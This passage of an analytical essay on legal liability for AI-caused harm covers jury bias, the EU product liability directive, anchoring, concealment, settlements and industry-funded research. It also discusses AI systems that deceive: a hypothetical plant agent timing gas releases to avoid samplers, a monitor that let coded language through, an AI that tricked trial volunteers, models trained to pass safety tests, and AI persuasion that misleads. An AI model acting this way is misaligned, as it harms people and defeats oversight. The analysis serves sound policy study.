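The researchers then tested whether jurors adjust their findings to get the result they want. Under some American rules, a victim who bears half of the fault recovers nothing. Under others, a company with 51% of the fault may have to pay everyone's share. Jurors who learned about such a rule and saw its effect on the payments crossed the threshold in only 10 of 258 divisions of fault (3.9%), compared with 3 of 131 (2.3%) among jurors who did not learn about it. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers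 estimated that the rules raised the share of findings that favoured the victim by 3.9 percentage points (confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6).

Of the few jurors who crossed the threshold, one reduced the victim's fault from 50% to 49% and gave almost the same explanation as before. Another raised the company's fault from 10% to exactly 51% after assuming that the company had promised to keep the data safe, which was not in the story. None of the few mentioned the money. Their behavior resembles that of Jerome Frank's old judge, who found the facts that would let his preferred side win. Most jurors did not do this, which is mildly reassuring.

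### When the law presumes the answer

The European directive on product liability, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, requires courts to make certain assumptions when evidence is missing. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

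Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if that kind of damage is typical of such a defect. Another rule eases proof in excessively complex cases, and the directive's preamble gives the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

Suppose the agent at our plant is a commercial product that obviously malfunctions and vents gas for months. The 15 neighbours per 10,000 who develop lymphoma sue its developer. The court presumes a defect because of the malfunction. If it considers lymphoma typical of such a defect, it also presumes causation for all 15, though the gas caused only 5 of the cases. The developer might rebut this with the same epidemiology that showed a relative risk of 1.5, which implies a 67% chance that each claimant's cancer had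 another cause. All 15 would then lose, whereas they would probably all win if no such study existed. The presumption determines which side loses when the cause is unknown, but the gas causes the same number of cancers either way.

There is a good argument for making the manufacturer lose. It built the product, holds the records and can commission tests more easily than a patient. If ignorance costs it money, it has a reason to keep logs and find out what its products do. The implant litigation is an argument against this. Pamela Johnson's lawyer asked the jury to hold the manufacturer liable unless it could prove that it knew its implants were safe. Studies that might have helped it began to appear in large numbers only in the following years. The directive requires more of claimants than that lawyer proposed, but a manufacturer sued on a false theory before the research is done could still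 pay for harm it did not cause.

The directive also avoids some disputes over who pays. Nguyen and colleagues note that when two or more businesses are liable for the same damage, the victim can recover the full amount from any one of them. A court need not divide the blame between a model's developer and the company that deployed it before the victim gets any money. This does not help if the court puts some of the blame on the victim.

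### Agreement on outrage but not on dollars

Nguyen and colleagues' study suggests that people are better at judging which of two parties is more at fault than at putting a number on either party's share. The researchers asked jurors whether each party had helped cause the harm, had a duty to prevent it, and could have prevented it. A party that came out worse on these questions received at least as much fault as the other in 84% of comparisons. But when two parties came out the same, their shares were within ten percentage points of each other in only 37% of comparisons.

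This problem is much larger with damages because, unlike a percentage, a sum of money has no upper limit. In *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (1998), Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein asked 899 jury-eligible Texans to judge accounts of people injured by products. Some rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was, some rated how severely it should be punished, and some set punitive damages in dollars. People largely agreed in their ratings, but their dollar awards varied enormously.

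Jurors can agree about a company's behaviour but not about damages because a rating scale has marked ends and a dollar scale doesn't. Three jurors may all rate the behaviour at 5 out of 6, but if one thinks a 5 deserves $500,000, another $5 million and the third $50 million, their awards differ by up to a factor of 100. Each may still award more in a worse case, so they would rank the cases the same way.

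Punitive damages express a judgment of conduct, so this experiment does not directly show that jurors are bad at valuing harm. Hospital bills and lost wages are already in dollars, and two accountants would probably reach similar totals. Pain, grief and the loss of a limb have no dollar amount to start from, and a juror who has to price them has the same trouble as one who has to price outrage. Kamuda's jurors awarded her nearly twice the compensation her lawyers requested. That amount is easier to understand as expressing how serious they thought her suffering was than as measuring it.

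Discussion among jurors may make matters worse. In *Deliberating About Dollars*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000) ran about 500 mock juries and found that deliberation tended to raise dollar awards. In 27% of the juries, the award was at least as high as the most generous member had wanted beforehand.

### Asking for more

Jurors who have no natural unit for measuring a harm look for a number to start from, and the claimant's lawyer usually supplies one. Psychologists call the influence of such a number anchoring. In *The More You Ask For, the More You Get*, Chapman and Bornstein (1996) gave mock jurors the case of a woman who blamed her ovarian cancer on birth control pills, and varied only the sum she requested.

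| Sum requested | Average award |
|---|---|
| $100 | about $990 |
| $20,000 | about $36,000 |
| $5 million | about $440,000 |
| $1 billion | about $490,000 |

Raising the request from $20,000 to $5 million multiplied the average award by about twelve. Raising it to an absurd $1 billion increased the award slightly further rather than lowering it. A larger request also made jurors think it more likely that the birth control pills had caused the ovarian cancer, though the pill actually lowers the risk of that cancer. This is more troubling than the effect on the award, because the sum a lawyer asks for cannot be evidence about what caused a tumour.

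In *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, Bystranowski and colleagues (2021) pooled later experiments with earlier ones and found that anchors influence numerical legal decisions in general. Real juries can depart from the number lawyers request. Kamuda's jury did so on compensation, but it awarded exactly the punitive damages her lawyers asked for.

A penalty on harm can still give the right incentive when awards are unpredictable, as long as their average is right. Anchoring moves that average according to what lawyers request, which may have little to do with how badly anyone was hurt. A fixed scale of the kind Shavell suggests would reduce both the scatter and the anchoring, but whoever writes it has to choose the numbers.

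### Payments that need no verdict

Some contracts avoid disputes about cause and value by paying out when a physical measurement reaches a set level. Jamaica has a $150 million catastrophe bond of this type, arranged through the World Bank. Investors put up the money and earn interest. If a hurricane's central air pressure is low enough as it passes through specified areas around the island, Jamaica keeps some or all of the money. Otherwise the investors get it back. The payout doesn't require anyone to count the ruined houses or show that wind, rather than poor construction, brought them down.

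Hurricane Beryl tore off roofs and flattened crops when it passed Jamaica in July 2024. The bond paid nothing because the storm's air pressure in the relevant areas was not low enough. Hurricane Melissa struck in October 2025 as a Category 5 storm, the highest class, and the bond paid in full. An early estimate by the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank put Melissa's physical damage at $8.8 billion, so the full payment covered less than 2% of it. The bond paid according to its terms both times, but those terms depended on air pressure, which in 2024 was a poor guide to the damage.

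A regulator could charge the sterilisation plant a similar fee for each kilogram of gas that the samplers at its fence detect. Suppose scientists estimate that each kilogram will eventually do $1,000 of harm. The plant would pay that sum at once, instead of decades later or never. It would pay for the five extra lymphomas among the 15 without anyone having to work out which five they were, and no lawyer would ask a jury for damages. Harm to neighbours would count equally whether or not they sued. Compensating the sick would need a separate scheme.

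The regulator would still need someone to establish that the gas causes lymphoma and to put a value on each case. Setting the fee would settle both questions once, in advance, so a mistake would affect every payment. In 1992 a regulator who believed the implant verdicts might have charged manufacturers a fee per implant for autoimmune disease, and precise sales records would not have made the fee more accurate. The fee would also no longer depend on whether anyone fell ill, which makes it closer to a price on conduct than to a penalty for harm. Unlike Jamaica, which cannot lower the air pressure inside a hurricane, the agent that runs the plant may be able to influence the measurements by choosing when and where the gas escapes and whether it passes a sampler.

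## Whether a capable defendant can change the finding

An agent that chooses when the gas escapes can change what a sampler records. Its owner can also pay to change what a court concludes from those records, usually by legal means such as hiring better experts.

In the earlier table of precautions, the plant did best by fitting valves, at a total cost of $70,000 a year. Suppose it can also spend $15,000 a year on experts and lawyers who reduce its expected award to 30% of the harm.

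| What the plant buys | Cost of care | Cost of influence | Expected damages | Plant's total cost | Expected harm to neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Valves | $20,000 | $0 | $50,000 | $70,000 | $50,000 |
| Influence | $0 | $15,000 | $30,000 | $45,000 | $100,000 |
| Both | $20,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |

The plant buys influence and drops the valves, because once it has good lawyers, the valves save it only $15,000 a year in damages and cost $20,000. The neighbours suffer twice as much harm as before and recover less than a third of it.

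Noise in the awards did not have this effect. When every award was 80% too high or too low, the plant still fitted the valves, because it could not affect the errors.

An inspector would be harder to corrupt in this example. Under strict liability, the plant would pay up to $40,000 to influence the court instead of fitting valves, because influence also reduces the damages it would owe even with valves. It would never pay more than $20,000 to deceive an inspector who checks for valves, since it could fit real ones for that. So a court would have to be at least twice as expensive to influence as the inspector to give the same protection. This assumes the inspector only has to see whether the valves are there. If she instead has to decide whether the plant is "safe enough", a well-written report might change her mind for much less than $20,000.

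Spending on evidence can also help a court. Suppose that a plant with valves can make its case for $5,000, because it has real maintenance records, while a plant without valves needs $60,000 for an equally convincing one. The careful plant then pays $40,000 in all and the careless one at least $90,000, so the owner fits the valves. The danger from a capable agent is therefore mainly that it might make a false account as cheap to support as a true one, and less that it argues well.

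### Merits and effort

The best-known formula for this problem comes from Hirshleifer and Osborne (2001), in *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle*, who modelled a lawsuit whose result depends both on the defendant's true fault and on how hard each side fights. As Luppi and Osório (2019), in *Argumentation Quantity and Quality*, write it, the claimant's chance of winning is

*p = F·x^α / (F·x^α + (1 − F)·y^α)*

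Here *F* is the defendant's degree of fault, from 0 to 1, *x* is the claimant's effort and *y* is the defendant's. The exponent *α* sets how decisive effort is. If *α* is 0, effort makes no difference and the claimant's chance is *F*. Hirshleifer and Osborne call a result *just* if the claimant's success equals the defendant's fault. This happens when *α* is 0 and also whenever the two sides make equal efforts.

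Take a defendant with a fault of 0.8.

| Defendant's effort, as a multiple of the claimant's | Claimant's chance if *α* = ½ | Claimant's chance if *α* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 4 | 67% | 50% |
| 16 | 50% | 20% |
| 100 | 29% | 4% |

If both sides have the same amount at stake and choose their efforts at the same time, the formula implies that they spend equal sums. A defendant who gets sixteen times as much useful argument per dollar therefore makes sixteen times the claimant's effort, and the claimant has no reason to spend more to catch up.

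The loss of incentive to behave well matters more than the lost cases. When both sides make equal efforts, a defendant who reduces its fault from 0.8 to 0.2 cuts its chance of losing from 80% to 20%. When the defendant makes sixteen times the other side's effort and *α* is 1, the same improvement cuts that chance from 20% to 1.5%, less than a third of the earlier reduction in percentage points.

Defendants often have more at stake as well. Hovenkamp and Salop studied antitrust suits in which a small rival accuses a dominant company of shutting it out. The dominant company usually has more to lose, so it spends more on the case. This lowers the claimant's chance of success, which in turn distorts settlements. They find that enhanced damages may reduce the problem but can't eliminate it. The plant likewise has more at stake than any one neighbour, because if one wins, others will sue.

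Ability can also distort a verdict in the claimant's favour. A claimant who makes sixteen times the defendant's effort wins 80% of the time when *α* is 1, even if the defendant's fault is only 0.2. Neighbours with a good AI lawyer might therefore recover damages for cancers that the gas did not cause.

Luppi and Osório doubt that unlimited effort can win any case. In their own formula, part of each side's argument is unsound, and the opponent can use that part. If both sides' returns to effort are constant and the court has no bias, the claimant's chance is

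*p = (a·x + (1 − b)·y) / (x + y)*

where *a* is the sound share of the claimant's argument and *b* the sound share of the defendant's. Suppose that *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.6. With equal efforts, the claimant wins 65% of the time. If the defendant tries sixteen times as hard, this falls to 43%, and it can never fall below 40%, because every extra argument hands the claimant something to attack.

This limit would protect the claimant against a capable AI if the AI's ability only let it produce more arguments. If the AI also finds arguments with fewer weaknesses, *b* rises. With *b* at 0.95 and sixteen times the effort, the claimant's chance is 10%. Luppi and Osório treat the strength of an argument as fixed by the case, though they say one could let it increase with effort.

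Both formulas are assumptions about how trials work, not measurements of them, and neither gives special protection to findings of harm or of conduct. In Hirshleifer and Osborne's model, *F* is the defendant's fault, so the model is directly about a judgment of conduct. It applies to causation only if *F* is taken to mean how strongly the facts support the claim.

### Higher penalties, better concealment

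Courts might respond by raising damages. If they tripled every award, using influence alone would cost the plant $105,000 in total, while using influence and fitting the valves would cost $80,000. The plant would then both fit the valves again and keep the lawyers.

But larger awards also make better influence worth buying. Suppose that spending $45,000 a year on influence would cut awards to 10% of their proper size. With ordinary damages, the plant wouldn't buy it, because its total cost would be $55,000, compared with $45,000 using the cheaper influence. With triple damages, the total would be $75,000, which is less than the $80,000 for valves and ordinary lawyers, so the plant would buy the better influence and drop the valves again.

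Sanchirico (2006), in *Detection Avoidance*, calls the underlying idea the detection avoidance principle. A higher penalty discourages violations, but it encourages people who still commit them to spend more on hiding them. Sanchirico was writing after the collapse of the energy company Enron, when Congress had broadened the crime of obstructing justice and the US Sentencing Commission had effectively doubled the sentence for serious cases.

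He thinks laws against cover-ups are less effective than they look. Punishing a cover-up gives the offender a reason to cover up the cover-up, and punishing that gives him a reason to add another layer. To discourage every layer, the law would have to punish each one more severely than the last. No court could reliably tell the layers apart, and the federal sentencing guidelines suggest lighter penalties for later layers.

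Tabbach (2010) is less pessimistic about concealment. Because concealment costs the offender money, it can serve as part of the punishment and replace something more expensive for society, such as prison. This argument is reasonable for people who might go to prison. It is weaker for a company that pays damages, because damages cost society little, and it fails for an agent that could conceal things at almost no expense.

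Sanchirico would keep penalties for concealment but rely more on procedures that exploit human weaknesses to make concealment less effective. Liars find it hard to keep a detailed story consistent, so courts can bar witnesses from using notes while letting the questioner use them. Conspirators distrust each other, so prosecutors can offer leniency in exchange for documents, which gives an employee a reason to keep copies.

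An AI agent can keep a long story consistent more easily than a nervous manager can, and two copies of one model may have no separate interests for a prosecutor to exploit. But investigators could question a preserved copy of the agent thousands of times, which they can't do with a manager. Whether they get that chance depends largely on whether the law requires companies to preserve a copy.

Sanchirico's argument also applies to judgments of conduct, and many of his examples, such as securities fraud, are offences of conduct. But penalties for harm are larger. If an inspector visits every year, a $21,000 fine is enough to make the plant fit $20,000 valves, and nobody would spend more than $21,000 to avoid it. A penalty for harm has to be $1,000,000 per leak, so escaping it is worth much more effort.

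### When opponents bring out the truth

In theory, a court can also learn the truth from people who are all trying to mislead it. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied a decision-maker who depends on interested parties for verifiable information. They found that if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, the decision-maker needs neither prior knowledge nor strategic skill.

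Suppose the plant vented gas for 50 hours, and both the company and a sick neighbour have the log. The company wants the judge to believe a low number, and the neighbour wants a high one. If the judge believes it was 30 hours, the neighbour will produce the log, and if the judge believes it was 70, the company will. Because any mistake hurts someone who can correct it, even a quite naive judge will end up with the true number.

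A sophisticated judge may not need two parties. If she knows what the company could have shown her and what it wants her to believe, she can assume that anything it leaves out would hurt its case, so the company does best to show her everything.

Gentzkow and Kamenica's condition for full disclosure is that, whatever the truth is, somebody must want it known. That person must also have the evidence, and the neighbour rarely does. If the agent keeps the only log, the neighbour may not know what to ask for. A court order to disclose documents helps only if the log is complete.

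The theory also requires that the court can detect any lie. *Strategic behavior at trial* (Botelho, 2001) describes a version in which parties may withhold information, but the court can freely check anything they report. A judge can check a date in a log but would struggle to check a simulation of how gas moved through a town over twenty years. A very capable defendant could produce analysis that no one else in the courtroom could check.

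*Competition in Costly Talk* (Vaccari, 2021) relaxes this assumption. Two fully informed opponents can exaggerate, but they must give up more to make larger exaggerations. The judge must choose one side. Under reasonable assumptions about what the judge infers from their reports, the judge learns the truth only part of the time.

In Vaccari's simplest example, the opponents are equally able and the cost of a lie is proportional to its size. A lie of one unit costs as much as winning is worth. If the facts are more than half a unit from the line between the two verdicts, both sides tell the truth. At a quarter of a unit, each tells the truth only half the time. The judge sides with whoever makes the more extreme report, and the formulas imply that at that distance she picks the wrong side three times in eight.

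The finding is therefore fairly safe from distortion in clear cases, but not in close ones. A lymphoma claim is close if the gas roughly doubles the risk of the disease, because that puts the evidence near the line between winning and losing. Vaccari also finds that when lying becomes easier for one side, the other side reveals less too. An agent that made it easier for the company to exaggerate would thus give the neighbours' lawyers a reason to exaggerate more.

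Vaccari contrasts this with an earlier model by Emons and Fluet, in which the judge can set any amount instead of choosing between two sides. Both sides exaggerate by predictable amounts in that model, so the judge can infer the truth. Defendants might therefore find it harder to distort damages than verdicts on causation, although the mock jurors who awarded more when a cancer patient asked for $5 million did not correct very well for exaggeration.

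Some economists have defended the optimistic theory further, and others have attacked it. Botelho reports that Froeb and Kobayashi found that rival litigants could lead even a biased jury to the truth in a model where gathering evidence costs money. Farmer and Pecorino then made the bias multiply the evidence instead of adding to it, and found that the trial could make the bias worse. *Adversarial Decision Making* models a court that must choose between two interpretations of the same evidence, each built by an interested party. An extreme interpretation is less likely to win but brings a larger payoff if it does, and the court's decisions are biased.

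The advantage this theory attributes to courts is mostly unavailable to inspectors. A company applying for permission to run a plant often faces no opponent, so nobody with a stake in the matter corrects its mistakes. That doesn't matter when an inspector can go and look at a valve, but a regulator reading a 600-page safety case for an AI model needs an opponent to challenge it, and she may be easier to mislead than a jury that hears both sides.

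### Paying the opponent to stop

A defendant can end a plaintiff's case by settling. Suppose eleven neighbours have lymphoma and each has lost $1 million. One of them sues, with a 50% chance of winning. If she wins, the other ten will use the finding to win as well. If she loses or settles quietly, they will never sue.

A trial would cost the company $5.5 million on average, half of the $11 million at stake, but would bring her an average of only $500,000. Any confidential settlement between those sums leaves both of them better off. If they agree on $2 million, she receives four times what she could expect from a trial and the company saves $3.5 million, but no court decides whether the gas causes lymphoma, and the other ten get nothing.

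When a company settles with a plaintiff, neither side has lied, and she has done nothing wrong by accepting. But the theory that opponents reveal the truth depends on her wanting it known, and the company has paid her to stop pursuing it. The company also gains most from settling when her case is strong, because a finding against it would then be more likely.

Settlements save years of litigation, and the medical studies suggest that payments usually bear some relation to the merits. An open settlement can also alert other victims, as the $408 million Sterigenics agreement presumably did, although the company admitted nothing. The harm comes from secrecy, so a legislature could let the parties settle but require them to report the injury, the product and the sum to a regulator, who could then notice if ten more people had the same disease.

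A defendant will find it harder to legally pay an inspector to drop a matter than to pay a plaintiff, because the inspector has no claim of her own to settle. Agencies settle some cases without formal findings, but an inspector's report that valves are missing, for example, normally exists before negotiations start.

### Research that defendants paid for

A defendant can also influence the research that courts rely on. After the tanker Exxon Valdez ran onto a reef in Alaska in 1989, a jury ordered Exxon to pay punitive damages. According to Krimsky, the company then began to fund research on litigation and cited that research in its appeal.

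The case reached the US Supreme Court in 2008. Sebok (2008), in *The Lessons of the Supreme Court’s Recent Decision Granting a Huge Victory*, recounts that the award by then stood at $2.5 billion, the largest punitive award ever made in a federal court, and that the justices cut it to $507 million. Justice Souter complained in his opinion that punitive awards were starkly unpredictable. But he refused in a footnote to rely on studies that had found the same, because Exxon had helped to pay for them, according to ABA Journal's *Souter’s ‘Great Mystery Footnote’ Disses Exxon-Funded Research*.

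The studies he set aside included *Deliberating About Dollars*, in which Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman found that discussion raised mock juries' awards. Exxon's funding is a reason to want replications by researchers whom no defendant paid, though the authors are distinguished and the funding doesn't make their result false.

It is unclear whether the footnote kept the research from influencing the decision. ABA Journal's *Footnote 17 in Exxon Decision Gets Dissed and Dissected* reports critics who say that Souter disclaimed the studies and then adopted their approach. An argument can still influence a court that declines to cite it. But Souter might have reached the same view from actual jury awards, so the case shows that Exxon tried to influence the law and got a result it liked, but it doesn't show that the research produced that result.

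Exxon's campaign concerned punitive damages, which punish conduct. It therefore counts against judgments of conduct at least as much as against findings of harm.

In 2000, Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro published a review of whether glyphosate, the active ingredient in Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup, harms people. According to the nutrition scholar Nestle (2026), the review found no harm from the chemical or its main breakdown products except eye irritation. It became one of the most cited papers on the subject. DTN's *Glyphosate Once Again in Science Debate* (2025) reports that regulators, including the US Environmental Protection Agency, used the review in assessments to approve the product.

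In 2017, a court case revealed that Monsanto employees had helped ghostwrite the review, according to ScienceAlert. The journal retracted it eight years later. The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025) quotes the editor, Martin van den Berg, who cited concerns about the authors' independence and the integrity of the cancer studies they presented. According to the retraction notice, Monsanto may also have made undisclosed payments to the authors, and readers can't tell which parts Monsanto employees wrote.

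The retraction does not show that glyphosate causes cancer. Bayer, which now owns Monsanto, maintains that the product is safe when people use it as directed. Some scientists also think the journal was wrong to retract the paper. Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* that the journal should reverse its decision.

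Even so, one paper was available to support both kinds of judgment. Regulators consulted it when deciding whether to allow the product, and Monsanto could cite it when denying that the product had made anyone ill. The paper was a review article, which must have cost very little to write compared with Roundup's sales. As Nesson said, general causation is open to later correction, but here the correction took 25 years.

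The regulators who used the paper did not discover who had written it. That came out through litigation, where plaintiffs who said they had been injured had a reason to look and a legal right to demand documents. This is good evidence for keeping lawsuits even where an agency already judges conduct. It also suggests that such facts can stay hidden when a company settles before it has to hand over its files.

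### How persuasive AI systems are

Exxon and Monsanto had to find and pay willing experts. An AI system could prepare an argument for each claim at almost no cost, so it matters whether such systems are more persuasive than people.

Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate social and political questions online, against either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. When the model knew a few facts about its opponent, such as age and political leaning, it was more persuasive than a human in 64% of the debates with a clear winner. Without those facts, it did about as well as people.

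Quiz questions, unlike political opinions, have known answers. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025) compared how well Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and humans paid for success could talk people into particular quiz answers. When the persuaders argued for the right answers, the AI raised scores by about 12 percentage points and the humans by about 8. When they argued for the wrong answers, the AI lowered scores by about 15 points and the humans again by about 8, so the AI's advantage was larger when it was misleading people.

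In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on almost 77,000 British participants. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

None of these participants was a juror, and none heard from an opposing lawyer. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) describes an older experiment that comes closer to a trial. Two copies of a model argued for opposite answers to a question about a story that the human judge had not read. The judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help, and more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate.

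This is roughly what Milgrom and Roberts would have predicted, because the experiment met their conditions. Both debaters had read the whole story, they were equally able, and software confirmed which of their quotations were genuine. The neighbours of a gas plant would not automatically have any of these advantages. The two results are consistent if persuasive AI is dangerous mainly when only one side has it, or only one side has the facts. If so, a court could protect itself better by giving claimants an equally capable system and full access to the records than by trying to make jurors more sceptical.

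Inspectors and human raters are also people, and they often hear from only one side. In that respect they are more like the quiz takers than the judges in the debate.

### When an AI system decides the case

AI systems are also beginning to make the findings. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a private body that resolves commercial disputes, introduced an AI arbitrator for construction cases argued only in writing. The association developed the system using more than 1,500 earlier awards. A human arbitrator reviews each decision before it becomes final.

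In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had earlier given to American federal judges. The judges had been swayed by how sympathetic the defendant seemed and largely ignored precedent, whereas GPT-4o followed precedent and was largely unmoved by sympathy. This is some evidence that an AI would not find facts to suit a sympathetic party. But the facts in the simulation were settled, so it offers little evidence about whether a model can tell which witness is lying.

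In 2025, however, two federal judges, one in New Jersey and one in Mississippi, withdrew rulings that contained errors. People in the judges' offices had used AI to help draft the rulings.

An AI assessor would probably increase agreement, as measured by kappa, because the same model will usually treat similar files alike, but it would not necessarily be more accurate. A single model used in both Illinois and Georgia would repeat the same mistakes, whereas separate juries make partly different ones. A defendant that appears before the model often could learn which arguments it overrates, and the errors would then systematically favor that defendant. Replacing human raters of conduct with a model has the same drawback. In DeepMind's MONA experiments, one monitor let coded language through.

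### Removing the warning signs

A defendant can also defeat the purpose of a penalty without misleading anyone. In Weil's example of the AI system that tricked people into a clinical trial, nearly all of the $2.01 billion the developer owed was for the risk of a catastrophe rather than for the injuries.

In a hypothetical case, the developer could spend $1 million to train the system never to deceive trial volunteers, without changing the chance of catastrophe, or $100 million to halve both risks. The first option avoids all the damages for deceiving volunteers and the second avoids only half, so a developer that wants to save money chooses the cheaper one. The volunteers are safer, and a court that finds no harm to them is right. But the catastrophe is as likely as before, and the harm that would have warned people about it no longer happens.

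Weil concedes that the prospect of liability could give companies a strong incentive to eliminate warning shots without doing much about the catastrophic risk. He proposes that courts award punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective way of preventing the small harm would also have reduced the catastrophic risk.

In the example, the cheap fix does nothing about the catastrophe, so the punitive damages would fall to zero and the developer would owe only $10 million in compensation. That removes the reward for hiding the sign, but it also removes the charge for the catastrophe, unless some other small harm is more closely tied to the catastrophe. A jury would also have to decide how a particular change in training would have affected a disaster that nobody has ever seen, relying mostly on evidence from the developer's engineers.

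Safety tests have the same weakness, since a developer can train a model to pass the test and leave the danger in place. But an inspector, unlike a court, can require the developer to record every time the system tried to deceive someone, before and after each fix, even when nobody was hurt. To hide the warning, the developer would then have to falsify a record, which is riskier than training the behaviour away and easier for a later investigator to prove.
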